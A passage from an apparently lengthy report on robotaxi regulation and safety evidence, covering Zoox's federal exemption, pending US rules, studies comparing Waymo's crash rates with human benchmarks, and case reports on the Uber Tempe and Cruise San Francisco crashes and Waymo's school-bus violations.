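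Zoox first tried to avoid the process by certifying in 2022 that its own vehicle, which has facing seats and no driving controls, met all the federal standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that claim in 2023. The inquiry ended in August 2025, when the agency let Zoox run the vehicles as demonstrations and Zoox stopped claiming that they complied.

Zoox then asked for a commercial exemption from eight standards. NHTSA took public comments (ConsumerAffairs, *Amazon's Zoox wins limited federal approval for its autonomous vehicle*) and granted the request on July 29, 2026, the first such approval for a robotaxi. The waived rules include those on windscreen wipers, mirrors, sun visors and manual brake controls (Motor1, *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*, 2026). Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep its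 remote staff in the United States.

The annual limit of 2,500 vehicles is unlikely to matter soon, because Zoox had a fleet of 105, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. The ban on fares mattered more, because Zoox had given the public free rides in Las Vegas since September 2025 but could not charge until August 2026. Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* notes that Zoox still needs permits from both Californian agencies before it can charge in San Francisco.

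Small rules can also add work. The CPUC requires a 19-point inspection that includes the wipers, rear-view mirrors and speedometer. Zoox's vehicle has none of these, so Zoox had to get an exemption from that requirement too. In September 2026 a commissioner proposed to make such exemptions unnecessary (CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026)).

NHTSA has therefore examined Zoox's vehicle much more closely than Waymo's, even though Waymo drives far more. Zoox's exemption is mostly about equipment. Morrison said that Zoox's systems exceeded the performance required of an ordinary car, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the software would "operate appropriately".

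Tesla's Cybercab also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. As of July 2026, Tesla had not said how it would get the car approved, but it launched the Cybercab in Austin that autumn. NHTSA opened an investigation the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Federal rules in preparation

NHTSA announced a new framework for automated vehicles in April 2025. The agency promised to remove rules that make no sense without a human driver, while continuing to investigate defects. It also opened its demonstration exemptions, which had mainly gone to importers, to vehicles built in the United States, and Zoox received the first exemption under the change.

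In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, but under a different test procedure. This was only a proposal, although the headline of Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) suggests the change was settled. On October 23 NHTSA proposed similar changes to the lighting rules. Manufacturers could fit cyan lamps that mark a car as automated, and any they fitted would have to meet a common standard, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). Comments closed on November 25.

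These changes would mainly help companies such as Zoox and Tesla, which want to build cars without manual controls. They would not have helped Waymo open its service any earlier.

A more important plan is to regulate driving itself. In July, Morrison said that NHTSA would define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A manufacturer could then know for certain whether its vehicle passed. On September 3 the Department of Transportation published a national strategy that includes this work. The strategy creates no binding rules, and it leaves vehicle regulation to the federal government and licensing and traffic law to the states (Mondaq (2026)). The first step will be a request for comments on what the standards should contain, so a binding rule is still several stages away.

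Congress has moved even more slowly. The House passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017, but the Senate never voted on one. A new bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require a safety case for every automated driving system, along with reports on serious crashes and mileage (FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026)). It would also override state restrictions. A House panel advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*.

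A bill on trucks has wider support. The House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, as part of a large package on roads and transit (Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026)). By June the full House had not voted on either bill. The truck bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard, and manufacturers would then certify their own trucks with a safety case. The bill would not authorise any truck to do anything new until the standard exists (FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*).

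### Washington, New York and London

In some cities, the law is clearly the obstacle to robotaxi service. In November 2025, Waymo said it hoped to open soon in Dallas, Miami and Washington. It has since opened in Dallas and Miami. In Washington, it has tested for two years and driven more than 300,000 miles, but the law still requires a safety driver.

Charles Allen, a D.C. council member, has proposed a bill that would allow driverless tests and then a limited passenger service by 2028. It would cap all companies' combined fleets at 800 cars and give ride-hailing drivers the right to organise, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026). Allen argues that the city should set rules first because it had none when Uber and Lyft arrived. Unions worry about drivers' jobs.

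If Waymo could have opened in Washington in 2026, as it planned, the law will have delayed it by about two years. That is longer than any plausible estimate of the delay in San Francisco, because Washington has no permit to apply for. A company there needs a new law, so it has to wait for politicians who may have little reason to hurry. With a slow agency, it could at least file its papers and answer questions.

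New York State requires a driver at the wheel, and Waymo has tested in New York City with one. Early in 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan for lack of support in the legislature.

Waymo hoped to open in London by September 2026. It had neither a permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency nor operating guidelines from the city's transport authority, and now does not expect to open until 2027, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026). Parliament passed a law for automated vehicles in 2024, but the government does not plan to bring it fully into force until the second half of 2027, and promised a separate permit scheme for pilots before then. The service is so far only a few months late. Waymo was still mapping the streets with safety drivers during 2026, so it is unclear whether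 it could have opened in September even with a permit.

### Germany and Wuhan

Germany's national law for driverless vehicles was in force by the end of July 2021, two months before California gave Waymo and Cruise their deployment permits. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority then approves the area where it will operate. The operator must also have a qualified person who can remotely shut the vehicle down or authorise a manoeuvre.

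Germany's early legislation did not bring early robotaxis. Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia was still testing in Hamburg with safety drivers in 2025. Waymo announced its first German city only in August 2026, and planned to begin with mapping and supervised tests (Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026)). Perhaps the double approval put companies off, but Germany also had no developer with a system as advanced as Waymo's.

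Wuhan, in central China, had a willing government and a capable developer. In August 2022 the city allowed Baidu, the Chinese search company, to charge for rides with no driver or safety operator in the car. The permit covered five cars in a 13-square-kilometre area, from 9 am to 5 pm. The city then enlarged the area and lengthened the hours, and by mid-2024 Baidu had more than 400 cars in Wuhan.

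Paid driverless rides began in Wuhan a year before Waymo's in San Francisco. But they began almost two years after Phoenix's, even though Wuhan's government was eager for robotaxis and could change its rules quickly. This again suggests that the technology determined when the first services launched.

### The case for approval before launch

It seems strange that a person must pass a driving test before driving alone, while software that will drive thousands of cars needs no test at all. Self-certification works fairly well for brakes because a manufacturer can measure the stopping distance and NHTSA can buy the car and check. Nobody has an equally simple way to measure driving skill, so the public has to rely on the judgment of a company that loses money every month it waits. Robert Sumwalt, a former head of the federal board that investigates transport accidents, told CBS News that self-driving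 cars should meet a higher standard before they become widespread.

The opposing argument also starts from the lack of a measurement. Marc Scribner, a transport analyst at the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, says there is no agreement on "what an appropriate performance standard is and how you'd test that" (Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026)). No company can prove a low death rate before it launches, so an agency has to rely largely on the company's documents. California's DMV relied largely on such documents in 2021, and the CPUC approved driverless fares without the data its own commissioner wanted.

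Regulators can't yet write a good pass mark for driving, as Scribner says, but requiring their approval may still be useful. A reviewer who reads a company's safety case may find a gap that the company missed, even if she can't calculate a death rate.

Regulators can also restrict or withdraw a permit. California's DMV let Waymo's cars use freeways long before it barred them in November 2026, so it had not caught their trouble with construction zones when it approved them. But once the trouble appeared, the department could order the cars off the freeways at once.

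The harm from a delay depends mostly on the size of the fleet. If an eight-month review held back a new service that would have driven a million miles in San Francisco, it would probably not cause any extra crashes with serious injuries, because human drivers would have 0.39 of them in that distance by Waymo's benchmark for the city. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would drive about 140 million miles in eight months. Human drivers would have about 29 such crashes in that distance, and a fleet with 95 percent fewer would have one or two. These estimates assume that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving, which isn't quite true.

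Based on these figures, a regulator should take its time reviewing a company's first launch and move quickly when a company with a good record wants to drive on similar streets in another city. The CPUC has been taking longer to review those expansions. Expansions to freeways or snow should get a slower review, like a first launch.

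## Crash records of driverless fleets

A regulator can move faster for companies with good safety records only if it can tell which records are good. In August 2023, the CPUC did not have the data to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Several teams have since made the comparison, and all found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often. Their estimates of the reduction vary widely, with one published figure for San Francisco at 90 percent and another at 35 percent.

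### The federal crash reports

Most of these studies use the same crash reports. In 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes of their automated cars on public roads if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA mainly wanted the reports to help it find defects and order recalls, according to *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). At first, companies had to report almost any contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment in June 2025 set minimum damage levels for reporting that are closer to those for human drivers.

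Human drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000. Many don't report even those crashes, often because they fear higher premiums. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A robotaxi carries expensive sensors on the outside, so a slight bump can do more than $1,000 in damage.

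These differences are large enough to reverse the result. For 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues found 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in the federal files, after removing duplicates and incidents that were not crashes. They judged that 308 of these were too minor for a reasonable person to have called the police. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles, so the remaining 64 give a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Police records for the same areas give human drivers a rate of 4.06. Counting all 372 crashes would raise Waymo's rate to 7.4, nearly twice the human rate.

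The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes such reports as a way to watch for safety problems, and describes studies that add mileage as stronger evidence for comparisons.

### Building a human benchmark

The comparison also requires the rate at which human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) describes how Waymo's researchers estimate this rate from public records.

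They start with the police-reported crashes in a county in 2022. They remove crashes on freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars, because Waymo's fleet consisted of passenger cars driving on ordinary streets. Then they count the crashed vehicles and divide by the miles that passenger vehicles drove on those streets, which they estimate from federal traffic counts. The result for San Francisco is 5.86 crashed vehicles per million miles.

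The researchers also adjust the injury-crash benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so they count every 68 reported crashes as 100, which raises the benchmark by nearly half. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The last step deals with the choice of streets. A taxi spends more of its time in busy districts than an average car does, and people crash more there. The researchers divide the county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres, work out the human crash rate in each, and average the rates according to where Waymo drove:

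benchmark = Σ mₛλₛ / Σ mₛ

Here λₛ is the human crash rate in cell s, and mₛ is the number of miles Waymo drove in it. Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.5. If a robotaxi fleet does three quarters of its driving downtown, its fair benchmark is 6.5.

This adjustment raised the San Francisco benchmark from 5.86 to 8.08 and the Phoenix one from 4.31 to 4.91. Waymo employees designed it, and it makes Waymo look better in both cities, but it does not always favour the company. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, so the adjustment lowered the benchmark at that stage. In Los Angeles, it hardly changes the benchmark for serious injuries.

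Waymo also leaves out an adjustment for time of day that would improve its comparison with human drivers. In San Francisco, its cars drove 40 percent of their miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24 percent for human drivers, who crash more per mile at those hours. Chen and colleagues found that the adjustment would raise the city's benchmark by 7 percent for police-reported crashes and 16 percent for airbag deployments. Waymo cannot apply it everywhere because the traffic counts behind the regular benchmark are annual averages.

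### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo uses this method on its public safety page. The table shows all crashes, regardless of fault, over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
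| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |
| Injury when vehicles collide at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% fewer |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% fewer |

Although there were only three crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval is fairly narrow, at a reduction of about 85 to 99 percent. Two of the three are probably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Arizona.

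Rear-end crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can avoid running into others by keeping its distance and monitoring the road, but it can do much less to avoid being hit from behind by a distracted driver.

Waymo's researchers also publish the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections, as in the table. Peer review seems to have made little difference to the results. Waymo (2023) announced 85 percent fewer injury crashes and 57 percent fewer police-reported crashes over its first 7.1 million miles. The journal version a year later gave 80 and 55 percent, according to Jang. Reviewers can check a method, but they don't usually verify a company's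 crash counts.

### Insurance claims

The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. It counted the claims that other people made against Waymo for damage or injury and compared them with claims against human drivers. An earlier version of the study weighted the human claims by the postal area where insurance customers lived, to match where Waymo drove.

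Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, according to Jang. These rates were 88 and 92 percent below those of human drivers, who would have had about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features, and Waymo's rates were still 86 and 90 percent lower.

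People with damaged cars have good reason to file a claim even if nobody called the police, so claims data avoid much of the reporting problem. Claims also reflect fault, which the crash counts ignore, because a driver who was clearly to blame has little to claim for. The study's main weakness is its small numbers. There were two injury claims where about 25 would be normal, so the true reduction could be as low as about 70 percent. Waymo staff also helped write the study, so it is not independent.

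### An independent count

The IIHS study of July 2026 is more independent than either of these. Insurers fund the institute, and they want to know how often robotaxis really crash. Two of the study's three authors wrote guidelines for such studies with Waymo's researchers, but they did their own counting.

The study began with 1,692 reports from several companies, filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates. For example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had each reported the same crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded about a quarter of these because the crash was on private property, a person had been driving, or the car had only hit something like a parking gate's arm.

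The three researchers then read the description of each remaining crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name. At least two of the three had to agree. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raised Waymo's crash count. The table gives the results for Waymo's driverless cars. The figures for human drivers exclude freeways.

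| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

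The Austin result is weak evidence because it rests on so few crashes. Waymo had two, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. Those counts are compatible with anything from a car much safer than a human driver to one nearly four times as dangerous. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own website reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

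The study's obvious weakness is that it depends on judgment. But Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if about 139 of the 308 crashes classified as too minor were actually reportable. As a check, the study compared how often the reports mentioned police involvement. They did so for 68 percent of the crashes marked as reportable, 42 percent of the maybes and 16 percent of the rest. Some of the classifications are surely wrong, but not nearly enough to bring Waymo up to the human rate.

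Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had between two and three. These numbers are too small to show whether Waymo did better or worse, but its longer record shows fewer cyclist injuries.

### San Francisco: 90 percent or 35 percent

Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while the IIHS reports 35 percent fewer crashes. Much of the difference arises because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figure is 76 percent. The table reconciles the two results using adjustments that Chen and colleagues calculated in 2024, so its second and third rows are approximate.

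| Comparison for San Francisco | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's page, injury crashes | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| The same, without the adjustment for busy streets | 0.67 | 4.9 | 86% |
| The same, also without unreported crashes | 0.67 | 3.3 | 80% |
| IIHS, injury crashes | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |

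The human rate for injuries is still far lower in the fourth row than in the third, mainly because the two studies define San Francisco differently. Waymo's benchmark covers only the city's streets. The IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and its surroundings, although Waymo drove almost entirely in the city during those years. The IIHS also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes as injury crashes because it excluded people who complained of pain but left the scene.

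Another problem with the 35 percent figure is that the San Francisco records probably omit many minor crashes. California requires police to send the state their records of injury crashes, but some agencies send only part of their records on other crashes, or none. In the IIHS data, injury crashes make up 53 percent of human drivers' crashes in the San Francisco area and 29 percent in Phoenix, and the true shares are unlikely to differ that much. The human rate of 2.40 is therefore probably too low, and 35 percent is too small a reduction.

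Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco seems to be about 80 to 90 percent lower than that of human drivers. Even if we combine the figures least favourable to Waymo from the two studies, which are Waymo's higher count of its own injury crashes and the IIHS's low human rate, Waymo's rate is 47 percent below the human rate.

### Comparing kinds of crash

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for these comparisons, so they leave out every other company. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) avoids this problem by studying the types of crashes automated cars have, which requires no mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort 2,450 crashes from the federal files into standard types, then compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

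The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The same was roughly true of crashes that involved no other vehicle. The finding about single-vehicle crashes is firmer. The model classified the type of crash correctly only 74 percent of the time, and Jang had no independent way to check how well it recognised turns.

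The mix of crash types cannot show that a fleet is safe, because it would be the same if the cars had ten times as many crashes of every kind. But rear-end crashes can give some idea of relative safety without mileage data. Nationwide, drivers rear-end others exactly as often as they are rear-ended. If being hit from behind depends mostly on how much a car drives, a careful driver will be hit more often than she hits others. Jang found that automated cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them.

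This would be misleading if robotaxis braked so abruptly that they caused others to hit them, but the IIHS data suggest that Waymo's don't. Per mile, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though with 13 such crashes the true difference could be close to zero.

Jang also found that the language model tended to reproduce the point of view of the companies, which write the crash descriptions themselves. Of 26 crashes in which the damage records showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the model correctly identified only seven. He therefore used the damage records for the rear-end comparison. A person or program that relies on the descriptions alone risks the same mistake.

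### Possible errors

Waymo supplies the mileage for its own study, the insurance study and the IIHS study, so an inflated figure would distort all three. But the figure would have to be greatly inflated to explain the results. The 64 crashes in the IIHS study would match the human rate if Waymo had driven 16 million miles instead of 50 million. The serious-injury rate would match the human rate if the true distance were about 14 million miles instead of 271 million. Waymo also reports mileage to the CPUC, which makes a threefold exaggeration hard to hide.

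Missing crashes are a more realistic worry. Companies file the federal reports themselves, and NHTSA penalised Cruise for not fully reporting a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo classifies an injury as serious only if the police report does, and lists the case as unknown until it has that report. The count of three may therefore rise, but it would have to reach 12 before the reduction fell below 80 percent.

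Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. That estimate covers only injuries per crash, and Waymo also has far fewer crashes. In the IIHS study, up to 21 of Waymo's crashes may have injured someone. If crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as crashes of occupied ones, the number would be about 29. Human drivers would have had about 85. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's deployed 95 percent less often than those of human drivers.

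Robotaxis may also add traffic because they drive empty between passengers. But with 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased, and no taxi service is likely to add that much driving.

### Harms outside the comparison

All of these figures are for ordinary streets. About 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS study areas happened on freeways, where Waymo did not carry the public until November 2025. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides a benchmark for freeways, but Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to use it. The good record on city streets therefore did little to help California's DMV when it had to decide whether Waymo's cars should stay on freeways. The record also covers too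 few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths.

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, as police records do. If a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane and a van swerves round it into a cyclist, the crash won't appear in the comparison with human drivers. The comparison also leaves out cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Human drivers do these things too, but nobody has a good count of how often, so it is hard to say whether robotaxis are better or worse in this respect.

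The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting. It is the right standard for judging whether replacing today's drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries, but it is a low standard for a sober, careful person deciding whether to ride in one of those cars. No one can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Other companies

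Cruise is the only other company with a substantial driverless record in the IIHS study. Its driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes, 32 of them in San Francisco and nearly all in 2023. To match the human crash rate for the area, Cruise would have needed about 13 million driverless miles there, which seems unlikely because Waymo had driven only a fifth of that in the city by the end of 2023. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which used early mileage that both companies had reported to the state, also found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo. The two companies had the same permits and operated in the same city in the same year, but their cars evidently differed considerably in quality, so Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies' records.

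Zoox had ten police-reportable crashes in the same period, before it opened to the public. All or almost all of them happened with a human supervisor on board. Zoox does not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate for later crashes.

Tesla's Austin service began after the period the IIHS studied, and its early rides were supervised. In 2025 Tesla also had its crash descriptions withheld from the public files as confidential. Researchers cannot repeat the IIHS method without those descriptions.

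NHTSA has no authority over Baidu's rides in Wuhan. Baidu's safety figures come from the company itself, and outsiders have no public crash list to check them against.

The IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place. Its president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Reporting mileage would take little work, since the companies already know how far their cars drive. It would also make it possible to identify another company like Cruise from its crash rate, before a single terrible crash draws attention to it.

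### What regulators and riders knew at the time

Almost none of this evidence existed when Waymo opened in Phoenix. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd found that Google's test cars had a crash rate 64 percent lower than that of human drivers, but those cars had safety drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) claimed only that 6.1 million supervised miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor crashes.

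The CPUC had a little more evidence when it voted in August 2023. Waymo had by then driven about a million driverless miles in San Francisco. Human drivers would have had about seven injury crashes in that distance, by Waymo's current benchmark, so the commissioners could have learned that the cars were not far more dangerous than human drivers, but they could have learned little about serious injuries. Waymo published its comparison over 7.1 million miles four months after the vote, and the IIHS study came out nearly three years after the vote.

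The evidence built up slowly because Waymo's cars drove few driverless miles at first. They covered about half a million in 2022, 9 million in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. If Arizona had required the 14 million miles needed to show a low rate of serious injuries, driving them would have taken Waymo about 27 years at its 2022 pace and about four months at its 2024 pace.

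## Case reports: failures after launch

Driverless mileage built up too slowly to guide regulators, so they mostly reacted to individual failures. Arizona suspended Uber's tests after a fatal crash in 2018. Cruise lost its permits because of a 2023 crash in San Francisco, and its owner closed the robotaxi business fourteen months later. Waymo has had no failure as harmful as either, but in November 2026 it lost the use of California's freeways over incidents that injured nobody.

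### Uber in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software was driving at about 45 mph with a safety driver at the wheel, so this was a failure in testing, before any launch. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can recommend rules but not make them.)

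The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres ahead. A car braking hard from 45 mph stops in about 30 metres. But the software first labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before it labelled her a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build a new record, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane as traffic does, although she was walking steadily into the car's path the whole time.

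The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. The safety driver got no warning during that second. Even after the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the crash entirely. By then it was too late to prevent the crash, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently with 0.2 seconds left.

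The vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it predicted the collision, it would have hit her at about 18 mph, ignoring the brakes' response time.

Uber had also turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests, which left the safety driver as the only protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the autumn before, and it rarely checked video from its driver-facing cameras. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

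Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks during tests, and Uber trained its drivers to watch for them. But the software did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk intended to cross. More test miles would not have helped much, since the cars had already encountered the situation many times.

Uber stopped its tests in every city the next day, and on March 26 Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber returned to public roads after nine months, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with two people in the car and a top speed of 25 mph. It was still limited to that loop in November 2019. In Uber's simulations, the software it had by September 2018 would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the engineers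 knew which crash they had to prevent.

The suspension applied only to Uber. Waymo kept driving in the same group of suburbs and opened its public service there two and a half years after the crash. By then, Arizona had still not adopted the application review that the NTSB had recommended.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove towards the far crosswalk, which a woman had entered against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her, threw her in front of the Cruise car and drove away. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then moved off, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

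In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) assembles a timeline from the two investigations that Cruise commissioned. While the woman was crossing its lane, the Cruise car more than doubled its speed because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The software was tracking her and the Nissan on paths that crossed, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She fell into the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would have avoided hitting her, but the software took another half second to send the command.

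In a more serious error, the software then classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over to the kerb about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", because a car at the kerb is usually safer than one in a traffic lane. Here the car could have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. It stopped earlier because her body made one wheel spin abnormally, which the software misidentified as a fault in the car.

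A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving, and it could move without their approval.

By the time Cruise briefed government officials the day after the crash, more than 100 of its employees had been told that its car had dragged a woman. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, wrote an account of those briefings, which the company later filed (Cruise, 2024). Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Executives were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after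 hitting her.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. The second finding deserves some caution because the firm interviewed no regulators and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024) also notes that the firm's clients were both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Cruise later agreed to a $500,000 fine over its false account of the crash, according to a headline in 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

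The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, mainly because it considered the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Cruise then stopped its driverless service in every city. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

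General Motors' executives said for more than a year that the robotaxis would soon be back (Mathews, 2024). On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding them, citing the "considerable time and resources" they would still need (GM, 2024).

Cruise recalled its whole fleet of 950 cars in November 2023 and changed how they behave after a collision. Repairing the software fault did not take fourteen months, but regaining regulators' trust was far harder, and Cruise was losing money throughout. General Motors might have given up on a loss-making business anyway, but the crash left Cruise with no driverless rides to sell.

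### Stopped school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. Waymo said the car was leaving a driveway that the bus partly blocked, and that the flashing lights were not visible from there. Such a position would be fairly unusual, and it cannot explain the 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, as counted by the school district there from the start of the school year to late November.

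The Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In a recall of this kind, the company sends new software to the fleet and files a report with NHTSA, without bringing any car to a garage.

The first repair did not fully work. Waymo had updated its cars by mid-November, but Austin's school district reported more illegal passes after that. In January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. Waymo may have solved the problem since, but the Austin figures cover too short a period to show it.

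None of this limited the service. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined.

### Blocked fire engines and stalled cars

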